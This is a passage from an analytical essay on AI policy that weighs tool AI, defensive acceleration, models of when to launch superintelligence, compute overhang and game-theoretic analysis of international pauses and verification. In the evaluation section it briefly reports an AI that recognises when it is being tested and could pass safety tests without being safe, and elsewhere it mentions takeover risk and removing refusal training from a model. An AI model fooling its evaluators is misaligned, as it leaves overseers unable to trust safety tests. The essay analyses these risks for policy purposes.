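Limiting development to tools could still be possible despite strong demand for autonomous general systems. Nielsen distinguishes dangers that customers notice quickly from those that harm other people or take years to appear. Three of the first commercial jets, the de Havilland Comets, crashed within a year. Sales never recovered, and rival manufacturers learned to build safer aircraft. Markets did much worse with leaded petrol and asbestos, and many car companies long opposed seat belt laws. Governments had to intervene in those cases, and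 often succeeded.

Agents pose both kinds of danger. Customers will quickly abandon an agent that deletes their company's files, so developers have reason to prevent that. But customers have little reason to pay more for an agent that is less likely to contribute to a catastrophe years later. Nielsen worries that fixing the visible problems will speed up development by making AI more attractive to buyers. Voluntary redirection therefore looks unlikely to last, and the plan depends on laws strict enough to make autonomy expensive.

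### Separating useful abilities from dangerous ones

Even a perfectly passive tool could help someone do great harm. Nielsen argues that people focus too much on whether AI will obey and too little on how much power it gives whoever controls it. An obedient system could be very dangerous in the hands of a doomsday cult. He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". Early twentieth-century physics, for example, looked entirely beneficial until it led to nuclear weapons.

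Developers now try to separate the two by training models to refuse dangerous requests. Nielsen describes an experiment by the biologist Kevin Esvelt's group with two versions of Llama 2, a model that anyone could download. Participants asked for help obtaining the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. The ordinary version usually refused, but a version without the safety training gave some of them nearly all the key information. The experiment shows that a model trained to refuse dangerous requests can still have the ability to fulfill them. It does not show how much danger the model added, because the participants might have found the information elsewhere with more time and effort.

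Separation works better when developers never build the dangerous ability. A model trained only to read X-rays cannot help anyone make a virus, however a user modifies it. Developers of general models have to restrict access instead. Aguirre accepts that governments would need to strictly limit which powerful tools companies may release for anyone to modify.

His plan is more convincing as protection against loss of control than against misuse. Removing autonomy makes an AI less likely to act against people, but a person who acts on a dangerous answer can do just as much harm.

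### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, focuses on defending against misuse. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. His examples include cleaner indoor air and faster vaccines against pandemics, software that is much harder to hack, and tools that help people judge whether information is true. He also prefers defences that do not put one company or government in charge of everyone's safety.

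Defensive acceleration is close to an older idea, differential technological development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted by Nielsen, defined as slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones. Defensive acceleration concentrates on speeding up the beneficial ones. It restricts nothing in itself, so it avoids most enforcement problems, and a country can begin without waiting for its rivals. Clean air and secure software would also be worth having even if advanced AI never arrived.

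Buterin did consider restrictions in a follow-up essay in January 2025. He favoured legal liability and, if that proved too weak, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two. AI chips would need regular permission from several international bodies to keep running. Such a cut would be far more drastic than anything in the basic programme.

Defence has its own limits. Nielsen thinks markets will supply too little of it, because many of the people it protects never pay for it. Defences also have to be ready in time, since a vaccine is of little use after the pandemic. And some weapons may be cheap to make and almost impossible to defend against. The only protection against such a weapon would be to keep people from discovering or building it, which is an argument for restriction.

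### What people would give up

Aguirre says the world might lose "surprisingly little" by doing without autonomous general AI. He argues that medicine already has millions of capable researchers who could do much more with better tools. He admits that cures for some diseases would take longer and that this would be a real loss, but he doesn't estimate how large it would be.

Carlsmith agrees that there may be many ways to get the benefits of advanced AI from narrower or less agent-like systems, but he questions how often they would be good enough. In the drug example, the answer may depend on which step is slowest. If it is predicting which molecules might work, a narrow tool could provide most of the benefit. If it is managing thousands of experiments, a tool that needs a person's approval at every stage could be much slower than an agent. Clinical trials would take years in either case,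 so an agent's advantage might be smaller than it first appears.

The loss could be greatest in safety research. Carlsmith thinks using AI systems to do alignment research is one of the best uses of any extra time, because human researchers are few and slow. A system that could do this work by itself would probably have all three restricted properties. Aguirre's rules would let its developer seek approval under tier 3, but the developer would have to guarantee the system's safety before using it to learn how to make such systems safe. A tool like Scientist AI, if it works, might help with the research without creating this problem.

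Carlsmith sees tool AI as a temporary stage, since a permanent restriction to tools would be hard to maintain and might eventually deprive humanity of most of what advanced AI could offer. Aguirre also leaves open a later decision to build more autonomous systems, once people understand them well enough and have debated the choice worldwide. Both therefore rely on the tools to help people prepare for that decision, and neither explains how long the restriction to tools would have to last.

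## Does delay lower the risk or only postpone it?

Tool AI, like the other plans, would delay superintelligence, and the value of that delay depends on how the risk changes during it. Suppose a superintelligence launched today would have a 20% chance of killing everyone. If a launch in ten years would carry the same risk, a ten-year halt would only postpone the danger, and about 600 million people would die of other causes in the meantime. If researchers used the ten years to cut the risk to 5%, the halt would save an average of 1.2 billion of today's eight billion people, about twice as many as would die during the wait.

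### Bostrom's case for a short wait

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares launching a superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He counts only the interests of people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. About 170,000 people die every day, and he assumes that a safe superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

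His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. It assumes that the average person has about 40 years left without superintelligence, and that with it everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching lengthens the average life if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so x can be as high as 97%. That limit depends almost entirely on the assumed lifespan. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

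Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. These are some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait | Never launch |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
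| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The longest delays are justified when the risk starts high and falls slowly. A high initial risk alone does not justify a long delay. If the risk is 80% and never falls, waiting leaves the odds unchanged, and some people die in the meantime. If the risk halves every year, a starting risk of 99% justifies a wait of only about five years, because most of the danger has gone by then.

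The results are more sensitive to value judgements when safety research makes little progress. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the best choice is to launch immediately. But if people value each later year of life 3% less than the one before, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If they also expect life after the launch to be twice as good, the best choice is again to launch immediately. Anyone using the model for policy therefore has to defend these value judgements as well as the forecast of AI risk.

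#### Where Bostrom would put the pause

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have a system that is ready to launch, because they can study that system and use it to help with the research. In one version of his model, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months and 25% a year for the next 12, which together cut it by almost half. After that, it falls by 5% a year. With an initial risk of 20%, the best choice in this version is to launch after about 16 months, just as the slower period begins.

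He therefore advises developing the system quickly, then pausing before using it widely, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In several of his scenarios, people alive today would even benefit from reaching that stage sooner.

The advice to hurry is the weakest part of the argument. Bostrom's model assumes that people can choose the speed of development without making the system more dangerous or the later pause harder to carry out. In practice, a race might bring several companies to the point of pausing at once, each afraid to wait. Bostrom recognises that nobody controls the timing and says that his analysis does not support any particular policy by itself.

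### Counting future generations

Carlsmith calls it "a morally glaring omission" to ignore future people when the whole future of humanity is at stake. Extinction would prevent them from ever living, while a delay of a few years would do them little harm. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that when future people are counted, even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely.

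Waiting still carries a risk for humanity as a whole, because a pandemic or nuclear war could destroy civilisation before a safe superintelligence could help prevent it. Carlsmith puts this background risk at 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% a century, rounding up an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord. For individuals, he uses a death rate of 0.75% a year, based on about 60 million deaths a year among eight billion people.

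If a safe superintelligence eliminated both dangers, delay would be worthwhile as long as each year reduced AI risk by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. Carlsmith thinks reductions of that size would be quite easy to achieve for at least a few years, though perhaps not for decades. This is his judgement rather than a measurement, but the required reduction is small if the starting risk is anywhere near 20%.

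Carlsmith also suspects that Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year is much too high. Bostrom gets it by dividing one by the 40 years that the average person has left. A constant rate of 2.5% gives that average, but it puts too many deaths in the first few years, because much of the world's population is young. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.75% of the population a year. The death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, so Carlsmith's lower rate suits a short delay better than one lasting several decades.

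Either background rate could change during a delay. Existing AI might increase the harm from waiting by making biological attacks easier, or lower it by helping doctors and governments reduce the dangers.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple model shows how much these rates matter. The AI risks in it are illustrative, not estimates.

Let R₀ be the chance that a launch today would cause a catastrophe. Suppose safety work reduces this risk at a constant rate k, so the risk from a launch after t years is R = R₀·e^(−kt). Let m be the yearly background risk. The chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is (1 − R)·e^(−mt).

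Waiting a little longer lowers the launch risk R at the rate kR, but it exposes people to the background risk at the rate m(1 − R). Delay is worthwhile as long as kR is larger. The best time to launch is when the two rates are equal, at R = m/(k + m).

With R₀ = 20% and k = 0.2, which means that the risk falls by about 18% a year, the answer depends on whose survival counts:

- For humanity as a whole, with m = 0.1%, delay pays until the risk has fallen to 0.5%, which takes about 18.5 years.
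- For a person alive today, with m = 0.75%, it pays until the risk has fallen to 3.6%, which takes about 8.6 years.

If k = 0, delay never pays. Other values of k give these waiting times:

| k | m = 0.1% (Carlsmith, humanity) | m = 0.75% (Carlsmith, individuals) | m = 2.5% (Bostrom, individuals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 0.02 | 72 years | No wait | No wait |
| 0.05 | 46 years | 8.5 years | No wait |
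| 0.1 | 30 years | 10.5 years | No wait |
| 0.2 | 18.5 years | 8.6 years | 2.9 years |
| 0.5 | 9.2 years | 5.2 years | 2.9 years |

Much of the disagreement between Bostrom and Carlsmith comes from m, the death rate. Someone who thinks safety research reduces the risk by 5% a year could support a delay of 46 years, 8.5 years or none, depending on whose survival counts and which death rate is right.

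Most of the benefit of delay comes early. For a person alive today, an immediate launch gives an 80% chance of survival when k = 0.2, and waiting the optimal time raises it to about 90%. The first three years of waiting raise it to 87%. A plan that holds for three years and then collapses could therefore still be valuable, provided that the collapse does not create new danger.

The model assumes that research can eventually remove the whole risk. If half of the initial 20% risk came from something safety research could not change, such as a government determined to misuse AI, the best wait for a person alive today would fall from 8.6 years to 5.6.

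Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) used a similar stopping rule and found that risks of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. It also warned that people who care only about their own survival should accept larger risks. In the table, too, a selfish leader has reason to launch years before launching would benefit humanity as a whole.

### What makes the risk fall

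Nobody has measured k, and there have been no launches of superintelligence from which to estimate it. But events in 2025 and 2026 give some idea of what raises or lowers k.

**Access to capable models** matters because researchers cannot easily study behaviour that has not appeared yet. Amodei's comparison of early models to bacteria implies that k was low in 2023. By the summer of 2026, researchers could study a real attack in which hundreds of agents cooperated. A halt that kept such models available would let this research continue, but researchers would gradually run out of new things to learn if nobody could build the next generation.

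**Automated research** could greatly raise k, because human researchers are few and slow. Anthropic's models have already outperformed two people on one safety problem, but the results on that problem could be measured. AI may be much less useful where people cannot tell a good solution from one that only looks good.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI would instead use the time to make people more intelligent and let them work on alignment. Carlsmith expects biological methods to take more than a decade, because scientists would have to develop the treatment before the enhanced people could do the research. Until then, k might be close to zero. Copying human brains into software could eventually speed up the work, but Carlsmith cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people are working directly on the copying technology.

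**Evaluation** is how people find out whether the risk has fallen. Bostrom adds safety tests to one version of his model, so that people launch sooner after good results and later after bad ones. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 years to 3 and reduces the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the risk. People benefit from the information in both cases. However, Bostrom's model doesn't allow for an AI that deliberately fools the tests. In practice, an AI that recognises when it is being tested, as GPT-6 Astra often does, might pass without being safe.

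Institutions affect how well people use a delay. Anthropic reported security repairs during its recent delay, which are progress on one part of the risk. OpenAI's pause in August was less encouraging, since another incident followed soon after the restart. Neither case shows how fast the risk of a takeover would fall during a longer pause, but together they show that stopping work doesn't guarantee better safeguards.

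Some of this preparation can begin before any delay. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should build their ability to respond to AI while avoiding heavy regulation in the short term. A government that already had skilled evaluators and good information could make better use of the first months of a pause. The pacing rules that the Institute for Progress recommends could also raise k by moving resources into safety research.

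### Overhang

The calculation so far leaves out overhang, which could let developers jump ahead when a restriction ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* asks whether companies would resume their old rate of progress or catch up to where they would have been. If they resumed the old rate, a one-year pause would delay every later model by a year. If they caught up, the delay would shrink or disappear, and people would have less time to adapt to each new model.

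History provides little evidence that such jumps are common. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* found a partial example in land speed records, but the rapid progress did not last and few people were working on the technology. It concludes that nobody knows whether AI would advance extremely quickly after a pause. Its examples are imperfect comparisons for AI because chips and AI algorithms have improved much faster than most of the inputs to older technologies.

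#### Chips

A chip overhang grows when a plan limits training but lets companies keep building data centres. At the seven-month doubling time cited for Plan A, the world would have about 11 times as much AI computing capacity after a two-year stop. The computing power used for training would jump once companies could move those chips straight into it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, two years of a pause that everyone obeys cuts the time a trailing developer needs to catch up from 12 months to about 5.7.

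Limiting the stock of chips would prevent most of this jump because developers would need to build more chips before they could catch up. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years and a very large data centre takes two to five years. But the limit would also leave fewer chips for medicine, business and safety research during the pause.

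#### Algorithms

An algorithm overhang is knowledge, so developers could use it as soon as a restriction ended. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of about 3.5 each year. If that continued for two years, the same chips could do about 12 times as much. With 11 times as many chips as well, developers would have about 130 times the effective computing power they had when the pause began.

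That figure is probably too high, because researchers need chips to test their ideas and a training limit would stop the largest tests. In the same paper's model, halving the growth in computing power also halves the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. This implies algorithmic progress would slow too. A chip limit might therefore reduce both kinds of overhang, whereas a limit on training runs alone would leave companies free to use their other chips for research.

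#### Deployment

AI can also spread suddenly when everything it needs is already in place. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) gives the example of the World Wide Web, which spread quickly because many people already had computers and modems. During an AI pause, companies might connect existing models to their files, payment systems and robots. They could then give a much more capable model the same access on the day it is released.

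The jump in capability when a delay ends would be worst if developers kept training better models but could not release them. The public might then go straight from a familiar assistant to one several generations ahead. Gradual release would give users and security teams time to learn from each version. A pause in training could have a similar benefit, because people could adapt to the models they already had. But this would only help if they used the time to add safeguards as well as to connect the models to more systems.

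#### When catching up adds danger

A faster recovery after a pause is not always more dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) separates the danger of moving to a new level of capability from the danger of spending time at each level. Suppose a developer moves twice as fast after a pause. If the monthly danger from moving to new levels doubles but lasts half as long, the total from those moves is unchanged. The developer also spends half as long at each level, so the overall risk from later levels falls.

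But if doubling the speed of development makes each month four times as dangerous, the total risk doubles even though development takes half as many months. This could happen if evaluators had too little time to examine one model before the next arrived. The case against overhang therefore depends on how much safety work suffers when development speeds up, and nobody has good data on that.

### When to slow down

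A year of delay may be worth much more at one stage of AI development than at another. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues for spending as much time as possible in the "critical window", when AI is advanced enough to show the relevant dangers and help with safety research but not yet dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe.

Suppose developers would normally pass through this window in 12 months. A six-month pause before they reached it would delay their arrival but give them no more time inside it. If the overhang then made them move 50% faster, they would pass through in eight months, and the pause would have removed four of the most useful months. Slowing development to half speed inside the window would instead give them 24 months.

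This is a good argument against stopping too early, and it is consistent with Bostrom's view that the best time for a pause is shortly before a system goes into wide use. It is less helpful for choosing a date, because nobody knows exactly when the window begins or ends, and a government that waited for certainty might miss it. Pausing late leaves little room for error if AI starts improving itself quickly. Staying in the window also gives thieves more time to steal dangerous models.

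The essay's solution is to start slowing down before the window and adjust the speed as evidence arrives. Its main tool is a limit on all the computing power companies use for research and development, since the final training run accounts for only about 10% of it. Raising the limit slowly would let researchers study stronger models and would release some of the overhang. A tax would discourage research below the limit, and a cap on individual training runs would make evasion harder.

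Even a limit that rises gradually becomes harder to enforce if it stays far below what developers could achieve. As chips and algorithms improve, more companies and countries can afford the computing power needed to break the limit, and they gain more by doing so. Regulators would therefore have to track this gap as well as the state of safety research.

### Three kinds of delay

A fixed-term stop ends on a set date, whatever the value of R. With R₀ = 20% and k = 0.2, a six-month stop reduces the risk to about 18%, and a ten-year stop reduces it to 2.7%. If k is only 0.05, a ten-year stop reduces it to 12%. A long stop on training might itself lower k. A fixed date is easy to understand and protects against an endless halt, but the stop could end while the danger was still high, releasing a large overhang. The hardwired pause would deal with part of that problem by shrinking the stock of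 training chips.

A conditional halt fits the test better in principle because it can last until the risk is low, but its exit condition may be too strict. If governments refused to proceed until the risk was 0.1%, the halt would last about 26 years in the illustrative model. Humanity's chance of surviving both dangers would then be 97.3%, only slightly below the best possible 97.7%. The loss would be much larger for a person alive today, whose chance would be 82%, compared with 90% for the best wait and 80% for an immediate launch.

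An exit condition based on the stopping rule would also depend on how quickly safety is improving. If researchers had stopped making progress, governments would have to choose between allowing a slightly stronger model for study, changing the research programme, and giving up on superintelligence. Waiting longer would make sense only if governments expected progress to resume.

A continuous slowdown has the best chance of keeping k high, because researchers regularly get new models to study. It also releases some of the overhang and lets people adapt to one generation at a time. But every step carries some risk, and if the slowdown is too mild, AI may reach a dangerous level before the safety work is ready. Regulators would need to be able to stop development completely when the evidence was bad, so the best version of a slowdown is partly a conditional halt.

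## Does restraint hold, or does development move to rivals?

All these delays lower the risk only if everyone who could build a superintelligence observes them. A government that stops its own companies has to worry that its rivals will carry on, openly or in secret, and those rivals have the same worry about it.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* uses the best-known model of this problem, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race, although both would prefer that neither did.

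Carlsmith thinks this model can make cooperation look harder than it is. If the danger is great enough, a country may want to wait as long as its rival waits, because even winning the race could kill its own people. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only by working together, and each is tempted to leave and catch a hare if he doubts the others will stay.

In Carlsmith's example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. The country's best choice also depends on how it values the futures in which people survive. Suppose it gives its own victory a value of 1, and both extinction and its rival's victory a value of 0. Let s be the value of the shared order that follows if both wait. These values are illustrative, as is the assumption that each side has an equal chance of winning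 a race. The country can then expect:

| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country waits | 0.9 × s | 0 |
| Country races | 0.5 | 0.25 |

If the rival races, the country does better by racing too. If the rival waits, waiting is better only if 0.9s exceeds 0.5, which requires s to be above about 0.56. At s = 0.7, waiting is worth 0.63 and the game is a stag hunt, while at s = 0.5 it is worth 0.45 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The extinction risks are the same in both cases, which differ only in how the country views sharing the future with its rival.

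A stag hunt can still end in a race. Let p be the chance that the rival waits. With s = 0.7, waiting is worth 0.63p and racing is worth 0.5p + 0.25(1 − p), so a country should wait only if it is at least 66% sure that its rival will wait. Verification could provide that confidence. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country would want to race even if it were certain that its rival would wait, so an agreement must also make cheating less profitable.

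Carlsmith points out that waiting can even be the best choice against a rival who races. Suppose the country values its rival's victory at 0.5, and two simultaneous projects raise the extinction risk to 80% because either could fail. Joining the race is then worth 0.15, while staying out is worth 0.2.

All of this depends on what governments believe about the danger. Suppose a government put the risk of extinction at 5% if it won the race and 1% if both sides waited. It would wait only if it valued the shared order at least 96% as much as winning. It might therefore race whatever its rival did, and see no reason to sign even a perfectly enforced agreement.

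Public statements in September 2026 gave little sign that Washington or Beijing saw a stag hunt. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quoted Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", a view that leaves little value in a shared order. The Week's *Will we heed warnings and slow AI down?* reported that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook", and that China had not indicated it would match an American slowdown. But leaders also say such things to strengthen their bargaining position, and the two governments did start talking about AI that month. Carlsmith warns that if each side treats the other's refusal as certain, the prediction can become self-fulfilling.

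### How quickly a secret project could catch up

A government that is willing to wait still needs to know how long a cheating rival would take to catch up. Suppose the leader stops, and a secret project has only 10% of the computing power that the leader used for its best model. The project can match that model without more chips once better algorithms have cut the computing power needed to a tenth. If the amount needed halves every h months, a project with a fraction c of the leader's computing power catches up after h × log₂(1/c) months.

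*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a project with 10% of the leader's computing power would need about 27 months to match the leader's current performance, and one with 1% would need about 53.

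A later paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls faster, with a central figure of sixfold each year. It combined the results of 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of capability. It compared models of different sizes built by the same method to measure how much capability extra computing power adds, and attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better methods. But only three families of Meta's Llama models had enough data for the comparison, and the estimates of the yearly fall ranged from none to fiftyfold.

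MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looked at the models that reached each level of capability with the least training. Their developers were in a position close to that of a secret project, which only has to reach a level someone else has already reached. Followers can learn from the methods and answers of earlier models, and a secret project could do the same during a pause while the leader's model remained in use.

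| Estimate | Yearly fall in computing power needed | Months to parity with 10% | Months to parity with 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 estimate | 2.8-fold | 27 | 53 |
| 2025 central estimate | 6-fold | 15 | 31 |
| 2025 upper end | 50-fold | 7 | 14 |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 7 | 13 |

Other evidence doesn't settle which row is right. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that algorithms had improved about threefold a year, but it measured the cost of running models rather than training them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that training requirements fall several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more. It also notes that some of this comes from better data, which a secret project would also have to obtain.

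#### What a pause would change

A pause would probably slow this progress, partly by limiting large experiments. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review that found the largest advances took a lot of computing power to develop and validate. Barnett found that about half of the innovations behind two recent models took very few chips to develop. These findings are compatible, because the innovations that took few chips may be mostly small ones.

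A small project might also benefit less from what it discovered. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), new methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Progress was also uneven. At the scale of 2023 models, switching from an older design to the transformer accounted for 72% of the measured efficiency gain, calculated logarithmically. A secret project might therefore make little progress for years and then catch up suddenly, so the average rate of progress is a poor guide to when its rivals should worry.

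Automated research would have the opposite effect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that improving algorithms is mostly intellectual work, which AI might take over fairly early. If a pause halved the historical rate of progress, parity would take about 53 months with 10% of the computing power and 106 months with 1%. If automation doubled the historical rate, parity would take about 13 and 27 months, respectively. A plan that stops training but leaves existing models running could both slow progress and speed it up, because a secret team could use those models as researchers.

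Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition controlling chips could be reasonably confident for at least a few years that nobody was building a world-ending AI, but he doubts that this confidence could last for decades. Even if a limit on chips succeeded, governments could still race to improve algorithms, because a government that cannot check for secret research may assume that its rival is doing it and start its own. Governments that foresee this might cheat early or never sign an agreement.

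### An agreement with a clock

*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan, combines the physical race with the incentive to cheat. In the model, a follower starts six months behind the leader. It advances at speed a through its own research, and also by picking up the leader's discoveries (diffusion). Diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the gap G each month, so the follower's total speed is a + δG.

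When the leader halts, the follower has less left to copy as it catches up, so it must rely increasingly on its own research. In the simplest version of the model, where research speed is constant, the follower closes the gap after (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG₀/a) months, where G₀ is the initial gap. A follower that initially gets about 80% of its progress from diffusion needs 12 months to close a six-month gap.

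During those 12 months, called the response window, the leader can discover a breakout and restart its own programme. As both countries keep adding chips, the window shrinks to 8.6 months after one year of full compliance and 5.7 months after two, although the visible gap between the countries has not changed.

#### What each government would pay for

Gan then assigns values to the possible outcomes:

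| Outcome for a government | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and its rival does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

These payoffs come from assumptions about survival, control of the future and the loss from pausing. Survival is worth 1 and full control another 4, which the two countries split equally if both pause. With a 10% chance of catastrophe and a loss of 0.2 from pausing, each country then gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The payoffs are ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries would race.

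With monitoring, a cheat who is discovered in time returns to a race worth 1.0. If the chance of discovery is q, cheating is worth 3.2(1 − q) + 1.0q, and it stops being attractive once q reaches 32%. As the window shrinks, inspectors have to find violations sooner to keep the same chance of discovery, so monitoring becomes more expensive. But no government will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing. In Gan's main example, the cost exceeds this gain once the window is shorter than 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

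| Terms of the agreement | Last month in which both governments would cooperate |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

Unlike the other figures, 31.8 months marks when the game stops applying, not when cooperation fails. Gan's pause is due to end after 36 months, and from month 31.8 a cheat would no longer have time to catch up before the pause ends. Matched safety research helps because it makes a joint pause safer and therefore more valuable. This reduces the temptation to cheat and raises the amount governments would spend on monitoring.

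#### What the model shows

Gan derives two general results. A follower that depends on copying needs longer to catch up than its lag suggests, and a growing stock of chips shortens the response window even if everyone complies. The exact number of months depends on inputs he chose. He assumed the values, the cost of monitoring, a fixed 12-month window for discovering cheating by the leader, and inspectors who never raise a false alarm. He took the follower's lag and initial catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and calculated the share of progress due to diffusion from those figures rather than measuring it. Even when all the conditions for cooperation hold, the two sides may still race if each expects the other to cheat.

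The chance of detection needed for deterrence is also lower than a frightened government would accept. With a 32% chance of discovering a breakout in time, roughly two out of three would succeed. Raising that chance to 90% would take six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, which would cost more than three times what cooperation is worth to either government in the example.

The result is worse if the countries are more alike. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. Even the six months that Scher and colleagues estimate for China is shorter than the 6.9 months the main example requires, so an agreement could not start unless monitoring were cheaper. If monitoring cost half as much, a window of about 3.5 months would be enough.

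Greater danger doesn't always make cooperation easier. When Gan replaces his assumed risks with those from the AI Futures Project's scenario, a race that begins at the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. A leader that discovered cheating then would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart development isn't credible. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous, and cooperation can then be sustained until month 10.4.

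### Losing a lead to an authoritarian state

Democratic countries could lose their lead in AI by regulating their own companies while authoritarian rivals keep developing it, or by giving those rivals time to catch up during a joint pause. Carlsmith thinks advocates of AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this. Some dismiss the concern because they doubt that anyone could control a superintelligence, so it would hardly matter who built one. But if there is a fair chance that the winner could control it, losing the lead might mean permanent domination by an authoritarian government. Someone who accepts that possibility can still support restraint, but has to weigh the risk of domination against the reduction in extinction risk.

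The loss depends on how a country slows down. In Gan's model, if both countries race, the chance that one of them causes a catastrophe is 80%. The leader can pause alone for up to 12 months without falling behind, and spending the pause on safety research lowers that chance to 29%. A lead is therefore useful for safety if the leader restarts in time.

Some domestic rules do harm in the same model:

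| Rule for the leader, while the follower races | Global chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| 5% of computing power for capabilities research and 25% for safety | 41% |
| Only older models may help with research | 87% |
| A monthly limit on risk | 97% |

The last two rules resemble the AI Futures Project's proposals for American law. Both make the leader's own programme safer but increase global risk, because they slow the leader most in the late, dangerous stages. This gives the unregulated follower time to reach the same level with worse safety practices. Fixed shares of computing power spread the delay more evenly. These results are a strong reason not to judge a national law only by its domestic effects.

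However, these figures assume that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other, perhaps through defensive action. If the follower's programme continues, the chance of catastrophe is 94% after a 12-month pause by the leader and 86% with the fixed shares. Slowing down alone does much less good if a less careful rival will eventually reach the same point.

A leader can also try to slow its rival. In the model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the follower's research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. Protecting research secrets may therefore extend a lead more than moderate controls on chips. Plan A's requirement to publish research would shorten the lead.

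### Why rivals struggle to approve each other's models

Within one country, a company can show its safety case to a government regulator that does not compete with it. The regulator can examine the design and training method, keep them secret, and decide whether the next step is safe. Companies still compete, as aircraft makers do while aviation officials certify their planes.

Carlsmith explains why this is harder between rival states. An international body would need experts who understand frontier AI, and many of them would come from the competing countries. If the United States had to explain a new training method to prove it was safe, American officials would assume China would soon have it too. The Chinese government would have the same fear about its own research.

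A leak could do lasting damage by helping a secret project make up for having few chips. Suppose a safety case revealed a method as valuable as the transformer, which is estimated to have cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2. At the historical rate of progress, a project with 1% of the leader's computing power would then match the earlier frontier in about 30 months instead of 53.

The governments could share everything, as Plan A proposes, but the leading country would have to give up its lead in algorithms and would be worse off if the agreement later collapsed. The governments could instead refuse to approve any new models, which would protect their secrets but leave no way to end the halt. AI might eventually check a safety case and report only the result, though both countries would first have to trust that AI. If one country imposed the rules on everyone else, it could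 keep its secrets, but this would concentrate power.

Gan's calculation leaves out this problem. It counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the military or commercial value of what inspectors learn. Gan cites work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself threaten a country's security. If that threat is large, his dates are too optimistic. A simple halt can avoid much of it, because counting chips reveals less than explaining how a new model works. Inspection becomes more intrusive when governments want to resume development, since approving new models requires such explanations.

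### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals might restrain each other without any agreement. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), calling it "mutual assured AI malfunction" by analogy with nuclear deterrence. If a country came close to building AI powerful enough to dominate the others, its rivals could sabotage the project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. Each country would hold back because it expected its rivals to stop it.

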